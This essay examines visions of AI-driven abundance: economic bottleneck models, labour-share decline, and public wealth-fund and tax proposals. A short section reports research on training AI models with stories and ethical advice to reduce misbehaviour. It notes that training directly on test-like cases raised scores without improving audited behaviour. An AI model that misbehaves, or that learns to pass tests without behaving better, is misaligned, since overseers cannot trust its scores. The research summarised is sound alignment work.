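Officials hear the same stories as everyone else, but they can order a response. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked his top general whether this could happen, and learned a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months later he signed a directive on the security of government computers. In Good Authority, Jones and Paris also mention research by Daniel Furman and Paul Musgrave, who found evidence that Tom Clancy's thrillers influenced foreign policy under Reagan and his successor.

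President Biden had a similar experience with AI. In 2023 he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about. Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI that autumn. But his staff had been working on AI policy for months, and he had already seen faked images and cloned voices, so the film was at most an additional reason to sign the order.

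Officials can withdraw their support when a hopeful vision fails to come true. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told a British research council that AI had fallen well short of what its enthusiasts had predicted, and the government cut most of its funding for the field. Public support for AI safety could fall in the same way if people predict a disaster by a certain date and it doesn't happen.

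Anecdotes about presidents are weaker evidence than experiments, because people remember a film that a president watched before issuing a directive and forget the many films that no directive followed. Still, these anecdotes fit what Tannenbaum and colleagues found about fear. Reagan heard of a specific danger and had staff who could reduce it. An official who hears only that superintelligence may end the world has no obvious next step, which is one reason a detailed plan such as *AI 2040* might influence governments more than another warning.

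### Stories as training data

These visions now reach AI models as well as people. Rudolf and Florence suggest that the worry that models might pick up bad behaviour from stories is stronger because models can increasingly identify themselves as AIs. A novel about a treacherous machine could then make a real one very slightly more likely.

In "Teaching Claude Why", published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether hopeful stories and other training could improve the behaviour of AI models. Older Claude models behaved better after extra training on stories in which AIs behave well. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped. The most striking result came from teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas.

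Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its behaviour in separate audits. A model can evidently learn what to do in one kind of situation without learning anything that carries over to others. The stories and the advice may have worked better because they gave reasons for behaving well.

The experiments show that stories can change a model's behavior, at least when a developer deliberately trains it on selected ones. They do not show that stories like *The Terminator* have made existing models dangerous, because a few well-chosen stories in extra training may have far more influence than one story among trillions of words. They also do not show that good stories would restrain a system much more capable than the older Claude models, or one with strong reasons to misbehave. Novelists therefore do not need to stop writing about treacherous machines.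 A developer who worries about such stories can leave them out of the training data or add better ones.

Most visions of abundance would make poor lessons for a model because they describe what people will receive and say little about the AI that provides it. A useful story would follow an AI that could get what it wants by deceiving someone, but tells the truth and can explain why.

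## Whether AI could end scarcity

Visions of abundance can persuade founders, officials and voters even if they are inaccurate. Whether AI could deliver abundance depends on which goods it would make cheap, which would stay scarce, and how much a shortage of one good would limit production of others.

### Which goods could become cheap

Korinek expects scarcity in the economist's sense to outlast any advance in AI, because people will still have to choose between uses of the same resources. In his example, a hundred million dollars spent on training an AI system cannot also relieve hunger in Africa. He also rejects the idea, which he attributes to Altman and others, that AI will sharply lower the price of everything. What people can buy depends on how prices compare with one another and with incomes. If the price of a robot falls from a tenth of a house to a hundredth, the price of a house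 has risen from ten robots to a hundred. Korinek thinks chips, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food.

Prices have already diverged in this way. According to official US figures, televisions of a given quality cost over 90 per cent less than in 2000, while the price of hospital services has more than tripled.

Korinek predicts which goods would become cheap by asking whether industry can produce more of their inputs. In 2024 one of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips cost around $60,000, partly because so few factories could make it. Companies can build more factories, and he is certain that the same computing power will cost much less within a few years. He expects robots to become cheaper in the same way. Goods that require mostly design, computing and labour could then become very cheap. Software and medical advice are the clearest cases, because an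 extra copy costs almost nothing. Clothes and furniture might also become cheap if robots can make and deliver them.

Land, energy and raw materials are harder to multiply. Some of these limits can be eased. People build skyscrapers where land is expensive, and nuclear fusion might one day supply far more energy. AI could speed up such inventions, but it could not create more land in central London.

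In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described a kind of shortage that no invention would remove. He argued that growth can give everyone more material goods but not more positional goods. One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody sees any better. University degrees are partly positional, because an employer who uses them to select the top tenth of applicants will demand something more once everybody has one. Houses by the sea are partly positional too. If 1,000 families want the 100 houses with a view and every family's income rises tenfold, the same 100 families will outbid the rest, at about ten times the price.

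Such rivalry could grow fiercer as other goods became cheap, because people would have more money left to outbid one another. It could also ease a little if robots built attractive towns in more places and people's tastes differed, though more building could not put everyone in the top tenth.

Korinek also expects that some people will still want a human therapist or childminder, and will prefer human footballers to better robot ones. The supply of these services depends on how many hours people are willing to work. AI would free many hours from other jobs, so this shortage should be much less severe than the shortage of sea views.

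### How a shortage limits everything else

A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses and operating theatres. A simple formula shows how much this kind of bottleneck could matter for a whole economy:

*Y = 1 / (0.8/A + 0.2/B)*

Here *Y* is total output, *A* is the quantity of everything AI can multiply, such as designs and diagnoses, and *B* is the quantity of everything it cannot, such as nursing and building land. All three start at 1, where *A* accounts for 80 per cent of costs. If AI doubles *A*, output rises to 1.67. As *A* grows without limit, the term 0.8/*A* shrinks towards zero and output approaches an upper limit of 1/0.2, or 5.

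| *A* | Output if *B* stays at 1 | Output if *B* doubles to 2 | Output if *A* can fully replace *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 5.56 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 9.26 | 80.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.98 | 9.92 | 800.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 10 | No limit |

The first hundredfold increase in *A* brings nearly all the gain, and the next tenfold increase adds less than 4 per cent. After the hundredfold increase, *A* is so cheap that less than 4 per cent of spending goes on it and the rest goes on *B*. The economist William Baumol noticed this pattern in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, so live music becomes more expensive relative to goods that factories make ever more efficiently.

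Even when output has risen almost fivefold, people have a thousand times as many diagnoses but no more nursing, or anything else in *B*, than they started with. For ending scarcity in the everyday sense, the limit on output therefore matters less than which goods belong in *B*. The things Amodei thinks could become limiting factors once intelligence is plentiful, such as the speed at which cells grow, are all candidates.

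The ceiling depends on how easily people can use more of *A* to make up for a shortage of *B*. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The formula above has an elasticity of 0.5. If the elasticity were 0.3, the ceiling would fall from 5 to about 2. At 0.75 it would rise to 125, and at 1 or more there would be no ceiling.

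The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the same reasoning to estimate how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at some kinds of work. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, and at an elasticity of 0.5, an infinite supply of it would raise total output by only about 2 per cent. They assume that work a person could do remotely at a computer accounts for a third of output. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, total output would rise by 18 per cent at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, and by 50 per cent at 0.5.

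These estimates are low partly because the calculation leaves everything else unchanged, so the office workers AI replaces produce nothing elsewhere. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the 18 per cent would rise to more than 75 per cent. That is too optimistic, since many accountants would make poor electricians, but some would retrain.

The general argument has some historical support. Jones observes in a separate essay that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, since a person still has to decide what to calculate.

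### Where forecasts of explosive growth come from

The ceiling disappears if AI can keep increasing *B* too. When *A* and *B* both grow tenfold, so does output. AI might increase *B* by controlling robots that nurse patients and build houses, or by finding substitutes for scarce materials. In the table's last column, where the formula becomes *Y* = 0.8*A* + 0.2*B*, machines can do anything people can, so a shortage of people doesn't limit output.

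Machines that can do all work can also build more machines. Suppose a stock of machines produces half its own value in a year, its owners reinvest half of that, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out. The stock then grows by 20 per cent a year and doubles about every four years. If AI researchers find a way to double what each machine produces, growth rises to 45 per cent a year and the stock doubles in less than two years. The extra output can fund more research, which can raise productivity again, so growth accelerates. Economists call this explosive growth.

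In Korinek's main scenario, from work with Donghyun Suh, AI and robots take over all human work within 20 years, after which the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. In another of their scenarios, some tasks always remain for people and growth stays at about 2 per cent. Korinek's simplest model of an economy with AGI leaves out land and raw materials, although he names both as likely bottlenecks. Growth of 18 per cent a year would multiply output about 27 times in 20 years, so limits on land and raw materials might start to matter quite soon.

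Other economists expect far less over the next ten years. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or less than 1 per cent in total over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel adjusted some of his assumptions and arrived at 0.7 points a year, or about 7 per cent over the decade. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the gap between these estimates and the explosive ones to different expectations of what AI will become. Most AI researchers expect AGI, while most economists do not, and the low estimates consider only systems like those of 2023. Acemoglu also left out any effect of AI on how scientists make discoveries because he thought large advances of that kind unlikely within ten years, but the mathematical results of 2026 make that omission hard to defend.

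Expecting AGI does not settle whether AI could end scarcity. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to bottlenecks, which economists take much more seriously than AI developers do. Jones and Tonetti show how much bottlenecks matter by simulating growth at two rates of machine improvement. They estimate that across American business, machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If AI continues this pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060. Since infinite income is impossible, this result means that growth would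 accelerate until something outside the model, such as a shortage of energy, slowed it.

Even at the faster speed, the explosion happens only if machines eventually do every task. When Jones and Tonetti assume that people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to half a per cent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. Their examples of work that may need people for decades include comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The need for people to do rewiring looks temporary, since a good enough robot could do it. But parents may want a human teacher however good the robots become, and slow growth would then result from that preference rather than from scarcity.

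The dates in these simulations deserve little trust. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over since 1950. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as it estimated, their advantage over people could fall from 3.6 points a year to almost nothing. The faster simulation also starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the American average of the past 150 years, so it probably reaches each milestone too early. Jones and Tonetti describe their figures as preliminary. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) still thinks faster growth is distinctly possible, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back.

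### Faster work and slower results

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks because programmers have used AI more heavily than almost anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, including agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and recorded 180 per cent more commits (bundles of related changes). But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more finished versions of their software.

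The gains shrank at each stage because people still had to review the code, combine it and decide when it was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. An elasticity that low would lower the ceiling in the earlier example from 5 to 1.7.

More new apps have appeared since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. In *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, Kirgis (2026) gives a reason to expect slow discovery, citing the economist Herbert Simon's remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". People have no more time to try apps when there are more of them. Demirer and colleagues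 do not cover software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may lie, and later AI tools may take over reviewing as well.

Scientists describe a similar pattern. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44 per cent thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. Of those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced. A growing backlog does not mean that AI has failed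 to help, because a longer list of ideas is useful if it lets scientists choose better ones. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

A randomised trial avoids these problems by comparing similar people with and without the tool. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes one in which the company gave 400 social scientists free access to its coding agent for two months. After six months they had started 14 per cent more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. That fits the bottleneck argument but only weakly supports it, because a paper in the field can take years and many in the control group were already using AI. For data analysis, 42 per cent of those with free access used AI, compared with 35 per cent of the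 control group.

Progress has been much faster in mathematics. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved other famous problems, and a proof needs no laboratory. The Google survey's lead author told Hall that mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, while biologists who predict what a protein does must make it and test it in a living system. Stanford's James Zou, who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that robots can so far automate mostly chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder.

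Anthropic's economists have tried to estimate how large this difference between fields could become. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with its AI models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the economists calculate that if AI did every non-physical part of research, output could rise 15- or 16-fold in fields such as computing, but only three- or fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical work. With today's AI, they estimate that output could about double in computing and rise 1.4-fold in chemistry. These figures come from a model, and nobody has yet observed gains of that size. Tripling biology's output would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would fall well short of Amodei's tenfold acceleration unless robots took over much of the laboratory work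 or scientists found ways to do without it.

More research may also fail to produce more important results. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes letting Anthropic's model look for problems that suited it. The model found connections between his exact calculations and a dozen other fields, including ecology and population genetics. Many were correct but of little interest until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered to them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats this as the next problem for automated science, because once reasoning is abundant, researchers have to choose which ideas to test by weighing how plausible each is, how much the experiment would cost and how much they would learn. AI may well improve at making that choice, since it is a reasoning task, unlike waiting for mice to age in an experiment.

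Even drugs found with AI can take years to reach patients. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last stage before approval, but the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. An exceptionally effective drug might get through faster, as Amodei argues, but researchers would still need several years to learn whether it is safe over that length of time. Policy and administration add further delays, and Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that much of the work of speeding up drug development has more to do with these than with scientific ability.

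### Shortages that technology would not end

AI already looks able to make knowledge cheap. It can write software, explain a diagnosis and prove theorems at a cost that will probably keep falling, and anyone with an internet connection can use the results. AI is also likely to lead to many more treatments for disease, though the need for trials will probably spread their arrival over decades. Cheap manufactured goods and housing depend on robots that can run mines, factories and building sites with little help. Nothing in economics rules out such robots, but AI's gains in software and mathematics are poor evidence of when they will arrive.

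Ending everyday scarcity would not require infinite income, or even explosive growth. World output is roughly $14,000 per person a year, so a fivefold rise would bring the global average to about $70,000, nearly four-fifths of today's American figure of about $90,000. But the result would depend on what the extra output was, because people who lack homes and clean water would gain little if it were mainly software and entertainment.

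Other shortages persist even though the technology to end them already exists. The world grows enough food for everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry because they are poor or live amid war. Many rich cities have the builders, materials and land for more homes, but planning rules forbid taller buildings. AI could make food and buildings cheaper without doing much to relieve either shortage.

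Law also creates some shortages on purpose. Korinek points out that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others, but that patents let inventors charge for their ideas, which gives people a reason to invent. When Gilead began selling its hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in the United States in 2013, it charged $84,000 for a course of treatment that researchers later estimated could cost about $100 to make. Korinek suggests that governments may want to reconsider patents if AI makes invention much cheaper, since society would then need to offer inventors less. Patients, insurers or taxpayers would still have to pay for clinical trials.

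## Who would receive the gains

Most people get their share of what their country produces through wages. In *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis (2026) cites official figures that put American wages and benefits at $15.7 trillion in 2025, about half of the country's output. If AI made the country much richer while employers needed far fewer workers, most households would lose their usual way of getting a share. They would have to own assets that paid them an income, or rely on people who did.

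### How machines can lower the labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. For much of the twentieth century it moved so little that economists treated it as roughly constant. In American business outside farming, it fell from above 60 per cent in 2000 to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures began in 1947.

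AI could raise or lower the labour share, depending on whether people become the bottleneck. In the previous section's formula, output needed both things AI can multiply and things it cannot. A hundredfold increase in the things AI can multiply raised the share of spending on the others from 20 to 96 per cent. If those scarce things were mostly human work, such as nursing, workers would gain the most.

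Pay falls when machines can do the work themselves. A translator who charges $40 an hour cannot keep charging that once software does the job equally well for $1, and the most the translator can charge keeps falling as computing gets cheaper. People can move to jobs that machines cannot do, but as machines take over more jobs, more people compete for the rest.

The labour share can also collapse without any cut in pay. Suppose workers produce 60 of a country's 100 units of output and machines produce the other 40. If the machines' owners then build enough new ones to raise machine output to 940, the workers still produce and earn 60, but their share falls from 60 per cent to 6. They can buy as many clothes as before, but the owners will outbid them for housing and anything else in limited supply.

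In such an economy, a household's income depends mainly on what it owns. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of all shares, and the poorer half about 1 per cent. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* draws the usual conclusion that wealth would mostly go to those who "own the robots".

### *Capital in the 22nd Century*

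In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing unless wars or taxes interrupt it, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Most economists thought he was wrong about the past, because when capital grows faster than the number of workers, the return on it falls and wages rise. For example, a second tractor is little use to a farmer who works alone.

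In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty could still turn out to be right about the future. If robots come to do the work without anyone to operate them, the return on capital would stop falling as capital accumulated. Whoever was richest at that point, or their heirs, would eventually own nearly everything. Suppose one family has $10 million, which grows by 8 per cent a year after the family's spending, and another has $100,000, which grows by only 2 per cent because the family spends most of the returns. The first family starts out 100 times as rich as the second, and after fifty years it is about 1,700 times as rich.

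Trammell and Patel also worry that the fastest-growing companies stay private, so only wealthy investors can buy into them. The stock market listings of 2026 have partly addressed this concern. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in it. But private investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, so they had already benefited from most of its growth.

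One proposal for spreading the gains is a steeply progressive tax on capital. Governments would have to agree on it internationally to stop owners from moving their wealth to wherever the tax was lowest.

Several of economists' replies to Piketty also apply to this version. Gregory Mankiw pointed out in 2015 that heirs spend their fortunes, divide them among their children and pay tax on them. He estimated that together these reduce a family's wealth by about 7 per cent a year, so it would outgrow the economy only if the return on capital exceeded the growth rate by more than 7 percentage points. A gap that large is rare today, but the gap would be 25 points in the previous section's example of machines that build more machines, where owners would earn 45 per cent a year after allowing for wear while the economy grew by 20 per cent.

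Competition between AI companies could pass most of the gains to their customers through lower prices. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations, and that consumers had received nearly all the rest in this way. But competition between AI companies would not make land cheaper, and customers would still need an income.

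The argument also holds only if machines replace people almost completely. Korinek's examples suggest that people will continue to want some services from humans. If the owners of robots spent a fifth of their income on human teachers, carers and performers, a good deal of money would still go to workers.

The usual objection to the tax itself is that it discourages investment. In the 1980s the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd built models in which the best long-run tax on capital was zero, even from the workers' point of view, because less investment meant lower wages. Later economists have disputed that result. The argument would also be much weaker in the future Trammell and Patel describe, since workers whom machines had replaced would gain little from more machines unless they owned some.

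### What has happened to jobs so far

The evidence that AI is already taking jobs is strongest for young workers. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a large American payroll company's records to track employment after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 13 per cent relative to people of the same age in less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. One explanation is that AI can replace a new graduate's textbook knowledge more easily than an older colleague's experience.

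Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records through 2024. Many workers used chatbots and said the tools saved time, but any average effect on earnings or hours was smaller than 1 per cent. The two studies are compatible, because a firm can stop hiring graduates without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. Both predate the AI agents of 2026.

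Other events affected the same young people at about the same time. American interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a 2022 change in tax law made software developers more expensive to employ. Brynjolfsson's team compared workers within the same firm to control for problems that affected the whole firm, but a firm short of cash may cut its junior programmers first regardless of what AI can do.

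The fall in the labour share is even harder to attribute to AI, because most of it happened before 2022. Economists have attributed it to cheaper machinery, competition from China, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms that need few workers for each dollar of sales. The labour share can therefore fall for decades without mass unemployment, but its past decline is little guide to how fast it would fall if AI could do most jobs.

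### A basic income from taxes

The most direct way to replace wages is to tax the people who gain and pay everyone. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month for all 269.8 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, which is a little over 10 per cent of national output and more than the federal government raises from personal income tax.

The gross figure exaggerates the burden, because many people would pay their own $12,000 back in higher taxes. The philosopher Karl Widerquist estimated in 2017 that a similar scheme, with smaller payments for children, would shift only about a sixth of its gross cost from net contributors to net recipients. Tax rates would still have to rise for almost everyone who worked, which might lead some of them to work less.

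A larger problem is that the federal government gets most of its revenue by taxing wages. If AI reduced wages, it would also reduce the money available for a UBI just as people came to need it. Fortune (2026) reports that Khosla, who thinks AI could automate 80 per cent of current jobs by 2030, expects income to shift dramatically from labour to capital. If that happened, the government would have to tax profits, wealth, land or consumption instead.

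Growth would change the sums more than any detail of the tax would. The table assumes a constant adult population and constant prices, and its highest growth rate comes from Korinek's main scenario.

| Growth a year, for ten years | Output after ten years | Cost of $12,000 for every adult | Payment if the cost stays at 10.5% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 10.5% of output | $12,000 |
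| 2% | 1.2 times as large | 8.6% | $14,600 |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 4.0% | $31,100 |
| 18% | 5.2 times | 2.0% | $62,800 |

At the growth rate Americans are used to, a modest UBI of $12,000 a year would remain a very large programme for decades. If the economy grew by 18 per cent a year, the same payment would take a smaller share of output within ten years than defence does today. But voters would have to keep raising it. In an economy five times as rich, people who still received $12,000 could afford more of what AI had made cheap but much less of other things, such as housing.

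### Altman's tax on companies and land

In "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021), Altman proposed taxing what people own. Every company above a certain size would pay 2.5 per cent of its market value each year in newly issued shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5 per cent of the land's value in cash. An "American Equity Fund" would distribute the shares and cash to all adult citizens. Companies could pay in shares even if they made no profit, and everyone would gain when the companies' value rose.

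Altman projected that within a decade 250 million adults would each receive about $13,500 a year. He valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double. He then took off about 15 per cent, because an asset is worth less once its owner must pay tax on it. A 2.5 per cent tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 per adult. Without the doubling, the payment would be $6,800.

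In the essay, Altman wrote that robots could build a house for little more than the cost of renting them, but his example assumed the house would be built "on land you already own". People who own no land would have to buy or rent it from someone who had done nothing to make it valuable. Economists have long favored land taxes for this reason, and also because owners can't avoid them by moving land to another country.

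The plan would be difficult to put into law. The American Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and courts have always counted a tax on land as direct. A poor state would therefore need a higher rate than a rich one, unless three-quarters of the states agreed to an amendment. Officials would also have to value every private company and plot of land each year. No government has adopted anything like the plan, although the idea of paying in shares reappears in nearly every 2026 proposal.

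### What companies have offered to give

Companies could also promise to share their gains before they know how large these will be. In "The Windfall Clause" (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed that AI developers sign a binding commitment to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In their example, a company would give nothing from yearly profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of everything above that.

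World output is about $115 trillion. A company whose profits reached 2 per cent of it would owe about $240 billion a year, or $29 for each person in the world. One whose profits reached 20 per cent would owe $7.8 trillion, or about $950 each. The promise costs a company almost nothing today because such profits are so unlikely, and it may look attractive while nobody knows which company will earn them.

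A company that did win would have the motive and the money to escape its promise. OpenAI has dropped a similar one. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said that anything more would go to its non-profit parent, but it abolished the caps when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received shares instead. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or about 0.025% of what it held at the end of the year. The foundation had only just received most of that wealth and has promised to spend $25 billion, but the wealth helps others only once the foundation gives it away.

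In October 2026 Anthropic also committed 5 per cent of its stock to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), its board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. As with the windfall clause, the public's share can grow with the company's success, but here the board decides whether it does. The fund might give to charities or pay "specific populations" directly, such as workers who lose their jobs. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the founders have pledged 80 per cent of their own wealth, and that with staff donations about 20 per cent of the company's shares should go to the public good.

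Five per cent of Anthropic is worth about $87 billion at the value the company reached on its first day of trading. Dividing that among the 342 million people in the United States would give each a one-time payment of about $256. Diamandis adds Anthropic's fund, which he values at $75 billion, to Musk's promise of one SpaceX share for every American child, worth $10.5 billion, and finds that together they equal about two days of the country's total wages.

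### Shares for the government

In its April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would get some of its starting money from AI companies and invest across the AI economy. The company calls its ideas "early and exploratory" and reports more than 400 responses by June.

By then Altman had been discussing a more specific offer in private: a government stake in OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that he had pitched it to officials months before it became a public issue. In July the Financial Times reported the size of the proposed stake, which The Free Press Journal gives as between 1 and 5 per cent of the company. OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing.

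The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases the stake's value on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Divided equally, $42.6 billion is about $125 for each American. If the fund kept the shares and paid out a 4 per cent return, each person would get $5 a year. OpenAI has since sought new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). At that valuation, the yearly payment would be about $7. For the same 5 per cent stake to pay everyone $12,000 a year, OpenAI would have to be worth about $2,000 trillion, nearly eighteen times the world's annual output.

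The offer would be worth more if other companies joined, as OpenAI wants, but Tom's Hardware found in July that Google, Meta and Anthropic had shown no sign of joining. Nobody has announced an agreement since. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points to a conflict of interest, since a government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money if it held back one of the company's models. The report of the offer appeared days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects the laboratories may be seeking insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Even if he is wrong about their motives, $5 a year is little compensation for making the public's regulator a shareholder.

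In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that progressive taxation is the natural response to a much larger and more unequal economy, and warned other rich people that if they resisted a well-designed tax, they would get a badly designed one. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, lists Amodei's later essay, "Policy on the AI Exponential", and OpenAI's paper among the laboratories' proposals for handling the industry's growth. Anthropic had earlier listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI as a policy governments might consider.

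### Sanders's tax of half the stock

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, wants to require every large AI company to give ten times as much as OpenAI offered. His bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on their stock. Thomson Reuters quotes him telling the Senate that stock is "far more valuable" than profits, which is true of companies that make hardly any profit.

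The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* sets out how the tax would work:

- It would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in sales of AI services, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, and later to others as they reached that size.
- Companies that also did other business would have to split it off within 90 days.
- A commission of seven people, whom the president would nominate from a list supplied by Congress, would hold the shares and use the votes that came with them.
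- Each year the fund would pay 5 per cent of its value to the Treasury, for direct payments and for services such as healthcare and housing.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates a first payment of more than $1,000 for every American. A 5 per cent payout from a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion, or $1,023 each. At 4 per cent, which the fund would be more likely to sustain, each person would receive about $820. At that rate, the payment would reach $12,000 only if the fund became nearly fifteen times as valuable. That would take 55 years if the fund grew by 5 per cent a year after payments, or about 15 years if it grew by 20 per cent.

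Most AI companies pay tiny dividends or none, so the commission would have to sell shares to make the payments. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, the public's half of each company would shrink to a quarter in about 14 years. Sanders wants the fund to provide both an income and control over AI companies, but unless the companies began to pay large dividends, the fund would gradually give up control to provide the income.

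The threshold would also give founders good reason to stop expanding their companies, split them up or start them abroad. A company with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $200 million would owe a 50 per cent stake. The tax would take existing investors by surprise, but everyone who started an AI company afterwards would expect to lose half of it. Altman's proposed tax of 2.5 per cent a year would also halve the original owners' stake, but over 27 years, during which they could keep building the company.

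Critics interviewed by The Center Square also raised the risk of companies moving offshore, though the bill includes rules against nominal moves abroad. Cameron objects to the comparison with Norway and Alaska because their funds grew out of oil, which can't leave the way programmers can. Sanders would answer that AI companies also drew on a public resource, because they trained their models on what millions of people had written, drawn and filmed. That is a good argument for giving the public a share, but it does not show that the share should be half.

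The Alaska Permanent Fund also gives an idea of how large a public fund must be. When it paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, it held over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident. That is six times what Sanders's fund would hold per American. The payment was small relative to the fund because the state spends much of the money on public services. In 2022 it paid more than $3,200.

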